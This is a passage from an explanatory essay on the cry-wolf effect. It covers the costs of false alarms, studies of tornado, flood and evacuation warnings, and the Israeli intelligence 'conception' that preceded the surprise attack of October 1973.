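But one mistake is much worse than the other. If attacks are that rare and the village answers him anyway, it loses about 11 over 5,000 weeks. If attacks come once in 500 weeks and the village ignores him, it loses about 791. *When should the fire alarm go off* reports a similar pattern in a more general model, in which underestimating the odds of a rare and very damaging disaster by a factor of 20 can do much more harm than overestimating them by as much. This is a good argument for caution when the probability is uncertain, but anyone can use it to justify a precaution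 by imagining a large enough loss, and a government can't pay to prevent every imaginable disaster.

The formula also assumes that the village survives the loss and carries on. If an attack would destroy the village, *L* has to include everything the villagers would have had afterwards. Raising *L* from 100 to 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.1 per cent, which allows up to 999 false alarms for each real attack. People may reasonably accept even more false alarms to avoid ruin, just as they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. But 999 mobilizations might ruin a country before the attack came.

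*C* also has to include any harm the precaution may do. If a mobilization costs 1 and carries a 2 per cent chance of an accident costing 50, its expected cost is 2 and the threshold doubles. If mobilizing makes an attack more likely, *e* can be negative, and then no probability of attack justifies mobilizing.

When the precaution against a suspected attack is to shoot, even one false alarm for each real attack may be too many. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The Americans had tracked the jet but hadn't judged it hostile. In July 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. McClelland thinks the *Stark* attack probably made commanders in the Gulf more willing to risk a false alarm, though he gives no direct evidence about what influenced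 the *Vincennes* crew.

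## Whether false alarms make people ignore the next warning

Evidence for the cry-wolf effect must show that false alarms caused people to ignore a later warning, because people who had heard false alarms might have ignored it anyway. When Hurricane Ike approached the US Gulf Coast in September 2008, about 40 per cent of residents under mandatory evacuation orders stayed, although officials had warned them of "certain death".

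Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes Carnation, a town where an evacuation alarm had repeatedly gone off by mistake. One resident said that if it sounded again she would wait to find out whether it was real, because "I just don't trust it anymore". Her account is direct evidence of a cry-wolf effect in one person. The mayor said he drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found that nobody else was coming. His account is harder to interpret, because if nobody came the first time either, earlier false alarms can't be the reason.

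Officials can also blame a cry-wolf effect too readily. In October 2018, flash floods in the Aude, in south-western France, killed 15 people. Forecasters had issued an orange alert, the second-highest level, and raised it to red only at six in the morning, when several towns were already under water. An interior ministry spokesman said that orange alerts were so frequent that people no longer took them seriously. But *VigiFlood* (Adam, 2020) cites a count of only three earlier orange alerts for rain and floods in the Aude that year. The last had ended four days before, after rain that soaked the ground and made a flood more likely. Residents may still have felt that orange alerts were routine, since forecasters also used them for thunderstorms, but the late red alert explains at least part of the failure.

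### How an earlier alarm could weaken the response

A false alarm can affect what people believe, what they feel, what they can afford, and who has influence over the decision.

| Mechanism | What the earlier alarm changes | What we should see if it is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Revised trust | How reliable people think the source is | People respond less to that source but normally to others, and correct warnings restore the response |
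| Habituation | How much fear or attention the warning arouses | Drills and repeated correct warnings weaken the response too, while a pause or an unfamiliar signal restores it |
| Exhaustion | How much money and how many people are available | The response recovers when the money and people do, whatever anyone thinks of the source |
| Blame | How willing an official is to order another response | A successor who wasn't blamed acts on weaker evidence |
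| Credit for doubters | Whose advice leaders follow | The response falls even if no adviser has changed his mind |

*Tale of Seven Alerts* (Lambropoulos, Yousefvand and Mandayam, 2021) distinguishes distrust from habituation in its discussion of emergency alerts on mobile phones. Someone who distrusts an alert reads it and decides that it is false, whereas someone who is used to alerts may not take in what it says. Phones also let people turn off some kinds of alert. Someone who does so out of irritation can then miss every later warning of that kind, including those they would have believed.

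The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz's 1984 book *Cry Wolf* describes his laboratory experiments on how people react to cancelled threats. But fear alone does not determine whether people act on a warning. A nurse who has heard many alarms may respond correctly without feeling afraid, while a frightened minister may do nothing.

A country that has just spent its emergency budget will struggle to pay for the next response, whether it spent the money on a real attack or a false alarm. This exhaustion is a cry-wolf effect only when a false alarm used up the money.

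Blame and credit for doubters matter mostly in organizations. In the previous section, about 92 per cent of the alarms from the watchman who demanded moderate evidence were false. An adviser who dismissed all of his alarms would nearly always be right and might gain an undeserved reputation for good judgement. A leader who then followed the adviser might ignore an alarm worth answering.

### What one false alarm shows about the watchman

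A false alarm can be a good reason to trust a source less. Suppose villagers don't know whether their new watchman is careful or careless. A careful watchman raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of quiet weeks, and a careless one in 20 per cent. A false alarm in a quiet week is therefore ten times as likely from a careless watchman as from a careful one so, taken alone, it is evidence that theirs is careless.

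Suppose instead that this is his only false alarm in fifty quiet weeks. He stayed silent in the other 49, which a careful watchman does 98 per cent of the time and a careless one 80 per cent. Each silent week is weak evidence, favouring "careful" by 98 to 80, or about 1.2 to one, but the evidence accumulates. Twelve silent weeks outweigh one false alarm, and 49 favour "careful" by about 20,800 to one. After allowing for the false alarm, the villagers' evidence still favours "careful" by about 2,080 to one.

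Villagers who remember the alarm and forget the silent weeks will reach the opposite conclusion, and each new false alarm will make them more certain of it. This mistake could do them great harm. Suppose the careful watchman performs like the one who demanded moderate evidence, with about 8 per cent of his alarms real. If the careless watchman detects no more attacks, fewer than 1 per cent of his alarms are real. If a 1 per cent chance of attack is enough to justify acting, the village should answer the careful watchman and ignore the careless one.

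People easily forget weeks without alerts because nothing happens in them. The psychologist Paul Slovic, whose work Adam summarizes, similarly argued that trust takes a long time to build and can vanish at once, because people notice a failure but not a day when forecasters were right to stay silent. What people expect from the next alert also depends on how they use the alarms they remember, and Adam's computer simulation gives residents different rules for this. Suppose the last three orange alerts brought 130, 20 and then 0 millimetres of rain. A resident who averages them expects 50 millimetres next time, a pessimist who goes by the worst expects 130, and someone who remembers only the latest expects none.

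The calculation assumes that the watchman's reliability doesn't change. If he might have started drinking last month, the villagers should give recent weeks more weight. If they already knew how often he raises false alarms, one more should hardly change their opinion of him.

### What happened when researchers varied the false alarms

A controlled experiment is the best way to establish cause, because the experimenter decides who hears how many false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked students to play the manager of a road maintenance company over 60 winter days. Each day a student could pay 1,000 dollars of play money to salt the roads or risk a 5,000-dollar fine if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20 per cent. The students saw a temperature forecast, and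 most also received computer advice on whether to salt.

LeClerc and Joslyn varied the chance of frost at which the computer recommended salting, using thresholds of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent for different groups of students. At 10 per cent, it recommended salting on 56 of the 60 days, and 68 per cent of those recommendations were false alarms. At 40 per cent, it recommended salting on 15 days, and 53 per cent of the recommendations were false alarms. The analysis covered 354 students.

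The students followed the advice significantly less when the threshold was 10 per cent than when it was 20 or 30 per cent. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that LeClerc and Joslyn considered this the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect in decisions about the weather, though they called its size moderate. Other researchers have cited the same experiment as evidence against the effect. Both readings have some basis, because raising the threshold from 10 to 20 per cent made the students follow the advice more, but raising it further to 30 per cent made almost no difference. A forecaster who already gave sensible advice would therefore have gained little by warning less often.

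The students may also have had a good reason to ignore the computer when its threshold was 10 per cent. Salting wasn't worth its cost when the chance of frost was below 20 per cent, and they could see from the forecast that some of the nights were fairly warm. Some of the apparent cry-wolf effect may therefore have been good judgement about weak advice. The experiment also compared a narrow range of false-alarm rates, 53 and 68 per cent, so it provides little evidence about what happens when 95 per cent of warnings are false.

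### Tornadoes and hurricanes

Most of the evidence from real emergencies comes from tornado warnings, because American forecasters issue many of them and about three in four are false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas where different shares of the warnings were false alarms. They allowed for other differences, such as the tornado's strength and how far ahead the warning came. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), they estimated 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

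That is a large effect, but Simmons and Sutter had no record of what the victims did when they heard the warning. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done. They telephoned households in 17 counties between 2008 and 2010, calling each county within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning, and completed 804 interviews. They then compared the answers with the official false-alarm ratio for the county.

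People took less protective action in counties where the false alarm ratio was higher. For each additional ten percentage points, the odds of taking any action fell by about 18 per cent. If half the households in one county acted, we would expect about 45 per cent to act in a similar county with a ratio ten points higher. The odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing fell by about 39 per cent.

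The reason is much less clear. About 65 per cent of those interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, where 1 meant "never", although in most of the counties more than half the warnings had been false. Neither people's sense of how common false alarms were nor their trust in local forecasters predicted whether they acted. These findings fit poorly with the theory that people keep count of false alarms and lower their trust accordingly. Habituation would fit better, since it doesn't require people to know the count.

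The counties may also have differed in some other way. Everyone in a county has the same official false alarm ratio, so on this question the survey compares 17 counties, not 804 independent people. Only 11 per cent of the households in the sample took part. Trainor and colleagues urged caution about the result.

The question is hard to answer partly because people disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41 per cent described a reasonable warning that turned out wrong, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35 per cent described a warning that nobody should have given, and a few of them mentioned lies. Forecasters don't tell the public afterwards which warnings were false, so one person can remember a warning as a near miss while a neighbour remembers it as a mistake.

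Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no sign of the effect in four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. The official false-alarm ratio for tornado warnings in a person's county did not predict whether they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to have acted. A likelier explanation than false alarms making people more obedient is that people who worry about tornadoes pay attention to every warning, so they notice more false alarms and also shelter more often.

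These surveys may have been poorly suited to detecting an effect. On average, 87 or 88 per cent of the tornado warnings in a participant's county over the previous five years had been false, and for about 30 per cent of participants, all of them had been. If people stop paying attention once more than, say, 70 per cent of warnings are false, comparing counties at 85 and 95 per cent would not reveal the effect.

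Other surveys disagree in much the same way. Sawada and colleagues describe a survey of 640 students in which the odds of sheltering fell by nearly 1 per cent for every percentage-point rise in the share of warnings the students believed were false. They also describe an online survey by Joseph Ripberger and colleagues, which found that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less and said they would respond less to a future warning. In that survey, false alarms had an effect over the long term, but recent ones had no significant effect. Missed tornadoes also reduced trust, so forecasters cannot count on regaining it simply by issuing fewer warnings.

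Research on hurricanes has mostly found no effect. According to Trainor and colleagues, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found in 1998 that false alarms did not significantly affect whether people evacuated in a later hurricane. One possible reason for the difference from tornadoes is that people can follow a hurricane on television for days and see why it missed them. A tornado warning often gives them only minutes, and if nothing happens they may never learn how close the danger came.

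Frequent false alarms probably reduce the response to tornado warnings, but by much less than in Aesop's fable. No survey found a community where everyone had stopped listening. The strongest evidence comes from Simmons and Sutter and from Trainor and colleagues, who studied what happened in real storms rather than what people said they would do. But neither team could control how often false alarms occurred, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

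### Whether stating the probability helps

If people lose trust because a warning sounded certain and proved wrong, telling them how uncertain the warning is should help. LeClerc and Joslyn tested this by giving some of the students the chance of frost along with the computer's advice. "Salt the roads; there is a 25 per cent chance of frost" is still sensible advice after a mild night, because the forecaster never said frost was certain.

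Students who saw the probability followed the advice more often, trusted it slightly more and made better decisions. With the threshold at the correct 20 per cent, their choices had an expected cost of 991 dollars a day, compared with about 1,050 for students who saw only the advice. Following the advice every time would have cost 920 dollars. For students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold to 30 per cent to reduce false alarms lowered the cost only to 1,033 dollars, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

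This agrees with the results of Bolton and Katok's game. In a follow-up, they replaced the probability with an explanation of how the forecaster used it to reach the recommendation. They found little evidence that this worked as well, so people apparently need the number itself. However, frost occurred on 18 of the 60 days in the road-salting experiment, so losses there, as in Bolton and Katok's game, were far more common than disasters are.

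### A model of trust in flood warnings

The simulation by Sawada and colleagues shows how a loss of trust could lead to flood damage. Each year the model randomly draws a river's highest flow, and a flood occurs if it exceeds the height of the levee. A forecaster estimates the chance of a flood beforehand and issues a warning if that chance is above a chosen threshold.

How much a warning helps depends on how well prepared people are. Preparedness, *P*, runs from 0 to 1 and is the average of two quantities, the memory of past floods and trust in the warnings. When a flood follows a warning, the share of the damage that still occurs is

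0.2<sup>*P*</sup>.

In the model, full preparation reduces flood damage by 80 per cent. Memory of flooding rises after a damaging flood and then fades by 2.8 per cent a year. In the basic version, trust in warnings rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood.

Suppose memory is at 0.4 and trust is at 0.8. Preparedness is then 0.6, and a flood that the forecaster correctly predicts does 38 per cent of its potential damage. Five false alarms then lower trust to 0.3. If memory hasn't changed, preparedness falls to 0.35 and the same flood does 57 per cent of its potential damage, even though the warning is just as accurate. Similarly, in one of the simulations, a run of false alarms between years 430 and 440 destroys much of the trust, and a severe flood in year 452 does more damage than it does in a version of the model without trust.

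In this model, trust doesn't change in a year with no warning and no flood, so the simulated society, like the villagers, ignores the times when it was right not to warn. In the basic version, trust can grow in the long run only if correct warnings outnumber false alarms and misses combined. The careful watchman, who raises eleven false alarms for every correct warning, would lose all the villagers' trust within a few years, however skilful he was.

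The forecaster's best policy depends on what damages trust most. When Sawada and colleagues set their model so that a false alarm reduced trust eight times as much as a correct warning raised it, the forecaster did better by waiting for stronger evidence before warning. Waiting mattered more when the forecasts were accurate, because an accurate forecaster can adjust the warning threshold over a wider range without making many more mistakes. Sawada and colleagues acknowledge that existing data don't fully support their rule for how trust changes.

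### A model of evacuation orders

*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) reaches a similar result without assuming that people are forgetful. In its model, an authority receives a signal from an imperfect detector, such as a smoke alarm, and decides whether to order an evacuation. The person in the building hears only the order, not the signal, and has to decide whether to leave.

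Problems arise when the authority and the evacuee have different stakes. Suppose there is real danger on 10 per cent of occasions and the detector is right 80 per cent of the time. A danger signal means a 31 per cent chance of danger, and a reassuring signal means a chance of just under 3 per cent. Staying in a real emergency does harm worth 100. The evacuee loses work worth 20 by leaving, so he wants to leave only if the chance of danger is above 20 per cent. The authority loses only 1 when he leaves and 0.5 when it gives the order, so it wants him to leave whenever the chance is above 1.5 per cent.

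If the authority gave the order only after danger signals, the worker would always obey. Knowing this, the authority would also want to give the order after reassuring signals, because it wants him to leave even if the chance of danger is only 3 per cent. But if it always gave the order, he would learn nothing from it. The chance of danger would still be 10 per cent, as it was before the order, and he would stay at his desk.

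The two sides settle between these extremes, where neither can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Because the authority is eager to protect the evacuee, it orders an evacuation after every danger signal and also after about 22 per cent of reassuring ones. The evacuee obeys about 29 per cent of the time, so he leaves in only a quarter of real emergencies. If the authority could commit to ordering evacuations only after danger signals, he would leave in 80 per cent of real emergencies.

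The evacuee in Rigos and colleagues' model ignores many orders because he understands the authority's incentives. The model covers a single decision, so he isn't strictly showing a cry-wolf effect, and neither were the neighbours who had less at stake than their watchman. He also ignores orders only if leaving is fairly expensive for him. In an example that Rigos and colleagues present as a cry-wolf case, leaving costs 200 dollars, and a danger with a probability of 0.05 per cent would do 1.5 million dollars of harm. The expected harm from staying is about 750 dollars even before anyone gives an order, so a rational evacuee would always obey.

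One possible remedy in the model is a better detector. If it were right 90 per cent of the time, the chance of danger after a reassuring signal would be only about 1.2 per cent. The authority would no longer want to give an order after such a signal, and the evacuee would obey every order. The other remedy is a larger penalty for giving orders. If each one reduced the authority's payoff by 2 instead of 0.5, it would save them for danger signals. Rigos and colleagues consider this penalty wasteful and prefer better detectors. They also recommend announcing drills in advance, so that people don't learn to treat an order as a probable exercise.

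### From households to cabinets and armies

Governments differ from households in ways that could make a cry-wolf effect either stronger or weaker. A family that shelters during a false tornado warning loses perhaps half an hour. A government that mobilizes for a false alarm can drain its funds, see officials resign and give more influence to people who doubted the warning. Surveys of households therefore provide some evidence about trust and habituation, but almost none about exhaustion, blame or credit given to doubters. These probably matter most when a response costs as much as a mobilization, so the weak effects in the weather research are a poor reason to dismiss the danger that a cabinet will ignore the next warning.

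A small loss of trust can have a much larger effect on a government's response than on households'. If the share of households that act on a warning falls from 50 to 45 per cent, one household in twenty loses protection. A cabinet usually makes one decision for everyone, so if its ministers were only just persuaded that mobilization was worth the cost, the same loss of trust could stop them from calling up any reservists.

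The model of evacuation orders fits the relationship between intelligence analysts and ministers fairly well. Analysts lose little by sending a warning and expect criticism if they miss an attack, while ministers must pay for the response. Ministers therefore have reason to suspect that analysts warn on weak evidence, and they may discount a warning even from a service that has never been wrong. An order to mobilize is different because the people who give it also bear much of the cost, so reservists can infer that the cabinet is serious.

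Governments have some advantages over households. An intelligence service, unlike a household, can keep a record of the quiet weeks as well as the alarms, and it can tell ministers why an earlier warning proved wrong. Ministers and generals also change jobs, so the person who receives the next warning may not have lived through the last one. Newcomers are less likely to be tired of alarms, though they may inherit their predecessors' files and budgets and hear from colleagues about who panicked.

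Governments usually receive too few warnings of war for researchers to tell whether false alarms make them ignore the next one. Forecasters issue enough tornado warnings to compare whole regions, while a prime minister may face two or three serious warnings of war in a career. An enemy, unlike a storm, can also stage false alarms to wear people down. An army can mass on the border, go home and come back, and it may choose to attack when its opponent is tired of responding.

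Historians have too few cases to measure the effect as Trainor and colleagues did, so they have to find out what the people involved thought at the time. The best evidence would be that a minister cited the last false alarm when he rejected a new warning, or that an official who had acted on similar evidence before refused this time because of what the earlier response had cost. A late response that followed a false alarm, as in Israel in 1973, is much weaker evidence, because the leaders may have had another reason to think no attack was coming.

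## The fixed assumption in Israeli intelligence before October 1973

Israel's leaders had another reason to discount the warnings. For several years, their military intelligence service had believed that Egypt was not ready to start a war. The official inquiry after the war, led by Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, called this belief "the conception". Israelis now use the Hebrew word, *konzepzia*, to criticize an assumption that keeps people from seeing the evidence against it.

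According to the Agranat Commission (1974), Israeli intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force at its main airfields. It also assumed that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt. It therefore considered war unlikely until Egypt had the aircraft, or at least missiles that could hit Israeli cities and so deter Israel from bombing Cairo.

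Under the second premise, Syria would never fight alone, so even a huge Syrian build-up was no sign of war while Egypt lacked the bombers specified in the first premise.

### Why analysts believed it

The evidence for the first premise was unusually good. Marwan had been giving the Mossad secret Egyptian documents since about 1970, including plans for crossing the Suez Canal. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, he reported that President Anwar Sadat wanted Arab allies, long-range bombers and Soviet Scud missiles before he would fight. The Israelis could therefore watch for the deliveries as a warning. Oren (2023) points out in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* that they didn't expect the Soviet Union to supply the bombers before 1974 or 1975.

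Israeli analysts then added their own belief that the Arabs would lose any war and therefore wouldn't start one. But a leader may start a war he doesn't expect to win on the battlefield if he thinks it will get him something else.

In late 1972 Sadat decided on a limited war. His army would cross the canal and hold a strip of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967, to force negotiations over the rest. He didn't need long-range bombers for that, because anti-aircraft missiles near the canal could protect his troops for the five miles or so they meant to advance. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* argues that Israelis saw victory in purely military terms and assumed that the Arabs wanted to reconquer the land by force. The premise that Egypt needed long-range bombers was still sensible for a war of reconquest, but Sadat was no longer planning one.

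After April 1973 Marwan, the best source for the first premise, contradicted it by telling the Mossad that Sadat had changed his mind. Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, later said he had passed on information about the new strategy, but Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, denied it. Scuds also reached Egypt that summer. Analysts argued over whether they had arrived and whether Soviet instructors controlled them, and decided that Egypt probably couldn't use them yet.

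### How analysts explained each sign

At the start of October, Egypt massed troops along the canal, called up reservists, cancelled leave and moved ammunition forward. The Egyptian press announced an exercise, Tahrir 41, scheduled for 1 to 7 October. Israeli analysts accepted this explanation because Egypt had held similar exercises before, although the Agranat Commission found that the deployments on the two fronts were larger than any before.

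An Egyptian exercise couldn't explain what Syria was doing. Syria now had 850 tanks and 31 batteries of anti-aircraft missiles near the Golan Heights, which Israel had also captured in 1967, up from 250 tanks and two batteries in May. The analysts thought Syria was afraid because Israeli pilots had shot down about a dozen of its aircraft on 13 September. On 3 October Aryeh Shalev, the head of research in military intelligence, gave Meir both explanations and reminded her that his service had been right in May. Brookings reports that she shook his hand and thanked him for calming her down.

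The Soviet evacuation was harder to explain, because an exercise would give the Soviets no reason to fly families home. Israel also intercepted a call in which the Iraqi ambassador in Moscow reported that the Soviets expected an Egyptian and Syrian attack. Zeira called the evacuation the "most problematic and serious" sign, according to Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening*, but still didn't expect an attack. In a 43-paragraph appraisal on 5 October, his service still rated the probability of war "low". The next morning, after Marwan's message had arrived, Zeira told ministers that the enemy could attack at any moment but doubted that Sadat would, according to minutes summarized in the Center for Israel Education's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010).

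Most of these explanations were plausible on their own. Suppose the chance of war this month is 1 per cent, and each of five signs is three times as likely to appear if war is coming as if it isn't. One sign raises the chance to about 3 per cent, which may not be alarming, but five independent signs raise it to about 71 per cent. An analyst who explains away each sign and returns to 1 per cent before considering the next will miss this increase.

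The warning signs weren't fully independent, because a single exercise could explain the troops, the reservists and the ammunition. But to believe that no war was coming, the analysts had to assume that, all in the same week, Egypt was holding an exercise, Syria was frightened, and the Soviets were acting for some unknown reason.

### Hussein's warning and the dissenting analysts

On the evening of 25 September, King Hussein of Jordan flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv to see Meir. He had met Sadat and the Syrian president, Hafez al-Assad, in Cairo two weeks earlier, and they had asked whether he would join an attack. He told Meir that, according to a very sensitive source in Syria, the Syrian army was in position to attack. She asked whether Syria would go to war without Egypt, and he said he thought the two countries would cooperate. He gave no date, and Egypt and Syria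 may not have settled on one yet.

The participants later disagreed about how explicit Hussein had been. Zeira claimed in 1993 that Meir had received a warning of war from a very senior Arab figure. Hussein, who didn't want other Arabs to see him as a traitor, maintained that he had known nothing of the war until it began. Brookings concludes from later Israeli and Jordanian accounts that he gave a clear strategic warning of war on two fronts.

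Meir telephoned Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, around midnight. The next day Dayan discussed the warning with Zeira, Shalev and others. They dismissed it as vague and probably guesswork, and thought the Arabs were too weak to attack. Dayan still went to the Golan and ordered some reinforcements, an inexpensive precaution in case they were wrong. By the outbreak of war Israel had raised the number of tanks there from 77 to 177, which helped to save the Heights, according to *Strategic Surprise—Always?*, an article by Azar Gat for the Israeli research institute INSS.

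Zusia Keniezer, the military intelligence analyst responsible for Jordan, had listened to the meeting from another room. He told Shalev that the king's message meant war with both Egypt and Syria. Shalev called him an "alarmist". On 30 September the CIA passed on more detail from Jordan, including a report that five Syrian divisions were ready to attack at twilight, but the Israelis told the agency not to worry.

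Intelligence officers in the navy and at Northern Command, which faced Syria, also thought the enemy was preparing for war. They had seen less of the secret material than the analysts at headquarters, and Northern Command's intelligence officer didn't know about Hussein's visit. This may have helped them, because they judged the forces in front of them without relying on Marwan's earlier report about bombers. But their views didn't reach the government, which received estimates only from military intelligence headquarters. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that one intelligence officer was reprimanded for predicting a Syrian attack.

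### Egypt's exercises

Repeated exercises trained the Egyptian army to cross the canal and got the Israelis used to seeing troops there. When an exercise ended in May 1973, the anti-aircraft missiles, many of the artillery units and much of the bridging equipment stayed near the canal. Egypt therefore had less to move in October, and fewer of its movements looked new.

Egypt deliberately used the October exercise as cover for the attack. It is less clear how far Egypt meant the earlier exercises to lull the Israelis, since an army planning to cross a canal would have needed the practice anyway.

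Egypt also hid its plan for war from most of its own soldiers. Israel questioned about 4,000 prisoners after the war and found only one who had known on 3 October that war would begin on the 6th. Of 18 captured colonels, four had known by the 4th. About 95 per cent of the prisoners had learned of the war on the morning it began. Most of the Egyptians whom Israel could have overheard believed they were on an exercise, so their conversations would not have revealed the plan.

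### The special means of collection

Israel had hidden listening devices on the Egyptian side of the canal, which officials called "the special means of collection". According to one account, they tapped telephone and cable lines and could pick up conversations in the rooms where the telephones stood. They ran on batteries that would have been dangerous to replace. In May they had helped show that the Egyptian build-up was only a drill, and senior officials came to expect the devices to give them at least 48 hours' warning of a war. That summer the Egyptians apparently found some other Israeli equipment, and from June the operators switched the devices on only for occasional tests.

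In the week before the war, senior intelligence officers asked Zeira to activate the devices. He refused because he feared losing them and was sure no war was coming. On the morning of 5 October, Dayan asked him whether there was anything unusual on the Egyptian lines. "Totally quiet," Zeira replied. David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, testified that he learned only after the war that the devices had been off. Bar-Joseph (2013), in *The “Special Means of Collection”*, regards this misunderstanding as the missing explanation for why Israel failed to call up the reserves despite its wealth of information.

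Zeira told Israel Hayom that the devices had in fact been on for more than nine hours, from Thursday night until 11 a.m. on Friday, and had picked up nothing of value. Yossi Langotsky, who commanded the unit that operated them, said this was only a technical check and had ended before Dayan asked his question. The historian Yigal Kipnis agreed with Zeira. He added that Egyptian commanders had sent the order to switch from exercise to attack by hand in paper envelopes, so the devices wouldn't have picked it up.

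How much the silence should have reassured Israel's leaders depends on how likely the devices were to pick up a real attack. Suppose Dayan put the chance of war at 20 per cent. If the devices would have detected nine attacks in ten, silence should have lowered his estimate to about 2 per cent. If they would have detected only one in ten, because orders were carried by hand, it should have lowered his estimate only to about 18 per cent. If the devices were off, his estimate shouldn't have changed. Israel's leaders took far more comfort from the silence than they should have, whether Zeira or Langotsky is right.

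### How the conception differs from the cry-wolf effect

The conception could lead analysts to dismiss even a first warning, because it made the threat seem impossible. The cry-wolf effect requires an earlier alarm, and people who have lost trust in one source should still listen to others. In 1973 Israeli analysts explained away reports from a king and the CIA, as well as aerial photographs and intercepted calls, which suggests a fixed assumption more than distrust of any one source.

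Hussein's case is less clear. Meron Medzini, who ran the government press office in 1973, writes in Middle East Institute New Delhi's *Revisiting the Hussein Warning to Golda Meir* that the king had already warned in April that war was inevitable and in May that an attack was imminent. Brookings says he had told the Israelis only that the situation couldn't last. If Medzini is right, the earlier warnings may have reduced the king's credibility somewhat. But the officials who dismissed his September warning said that it was vague and that the Arabs were weak, and they could have raised both objections even if he had never warned them before.

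The two mechanisms can also strengthen each other. Zeira once described a red parrot that predicts war every day and a blue parrot that predicts peace, and asked which people would believe after the blue parrot had been right for thousands of days. The blue parrot would still predict peace on the morning of an attack, as would an adviser who dismisses every alarm.

A long peace is some evidence for an assumption like the conception. Suppose analysts are 95 per cent sure that the conception is right, and think that if it is wrong there is a 10 per cent chance of an attack in any month. After a year without an attack, they should be about 98.5 per cent sure. Suppose instead that they are 95 per cent sure during an alarm, when a wrong conception would mean a 50 per cent chance of attack. If no attack follows, they should be about 97.4 per cent sure, so a single false alarm should raise their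 confidence as much as six or seven ordinary months of peace.

An alarm that no attack follows can therefore discredit the people who raised it and strengthen the belief they were challenging. Shalev cited the May alarm in support of that belief when he reassured Meir. But if Egypt had only postponed an attack in May, as some historians believe, the absence of an attack gave the conception much less support. The calculation also assumes that Egypt's plans were fixed, but Sadat had changed them.

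### The Agranat Commission and its critics

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. First, analysts clung to the conception after it had become obsolete. Second, Zeira had promised, without grounds, to give enough notice of an all-out attack for an orderly call-up of the reserves, and the army had built its defence plans on this promise. Third, his service misread many warnings in the last days before the war. The commission also found a serious weakness in the government's receiving estimates from only one body.

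The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and Elazar. Zeira had been in the job for only a year and had inherited the conception, but the commission thought he had made it more rigid. Shalev testified that he had been willing to re-examine the conception, but the commission found that his assessments had never departed from it. The commission cleared Dayan and praised Meir's decisions on the morning of the war.

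JTA's *Agranat Report Seen as Whitewash of the Political Establishment* shows that many Israelis didn't accept that ministers were blameless. Dayan had his own reasons to expect peace. In a July 1973 speech, which Zaki Shalom examines in INSS's *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*, he stressed that neither superpower wanted a war, and he thought the Arab states were weak. Kipnis (2023) describes secret understandings between Meir and President Nixon in December 1971. Israel would continue to receive American aircraft, and political steps towards peace would in effect be frozen. This left Sadat with little to gain from waiting, but Kipnis believes that Dayan still expected him to try diplomacy again before attacking.

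Oren argues that the important assumption was that the regular army could stop an attack without the reserves, not that war was unlikely. By 5 October, he writes, Israel's leaders had stopped relying on the low estimate of the chance of war and wanted the regular army on full alert, though he says it wasn't. Their confidence in the regular army explains why they still didn't call up the reserves, which the commission's account of the conception leaves unexplained. But the two beliefs also supported each other, because confidence in the army gave leaders less reason to worry about a mistaken estimate, and the low estimate gave them less reason to test that confidence.

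Zeira's personality explains some of the failure, especially the decision about the listening devices, which he made alone. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2014), Bar-Joseph cites a psychological study that found Zeira had little tolerance for ambiguity, but thinks Zeira's motives will probably remain a mystery. Zeira's personality can't explain the origin of the conception, which predated his appointment. American intelligence also accepted the conception, but it was relying on the Israelis and hadn't reached that view independently.

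In his INSS article, Gat doubts that personality or closed minds can explain surprise in general. He lists 13 surprise attacks that opened wars in the twentieth century and finds that all of them succeeded, whoever was in charge of the defending side. He gives little weight to the objection that attackers may have called off other attempts when they found their opponents ready. The objection probably deserves more weight, because an attack that never happened leaves few traces. His list is still a good reason not to blame the whole failure on Zeira.

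Some intelligence scholars blame poor analytic methods instead. Israeli analysts relied on experience and intuition and had no regular procedure for comparing rival explanations of the same evidence. This is probably true, but it describes how they came to hold on to the conception, so it isn't really a competing explanation of the failure.

Egyptian deception explains the exercise but not the Syrian tanks or the Soviet evacuation. Zeira came to believe that Marwan was a double agent who had planted the conception. Most experts disagree, and the Mossad also rejected the claim in repeated reviews. It would have been odd for Egypt to plant the idea and then let Marwan report that Sadat had given it up.

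### How to recognize an entrenched assumption

Oren is right that analysts can't work without assumptions, and an assumption isn't entrenched just because it turned out to be wrong. Analysts relying on the conception had also discounted the build-up in May, and no war followed.

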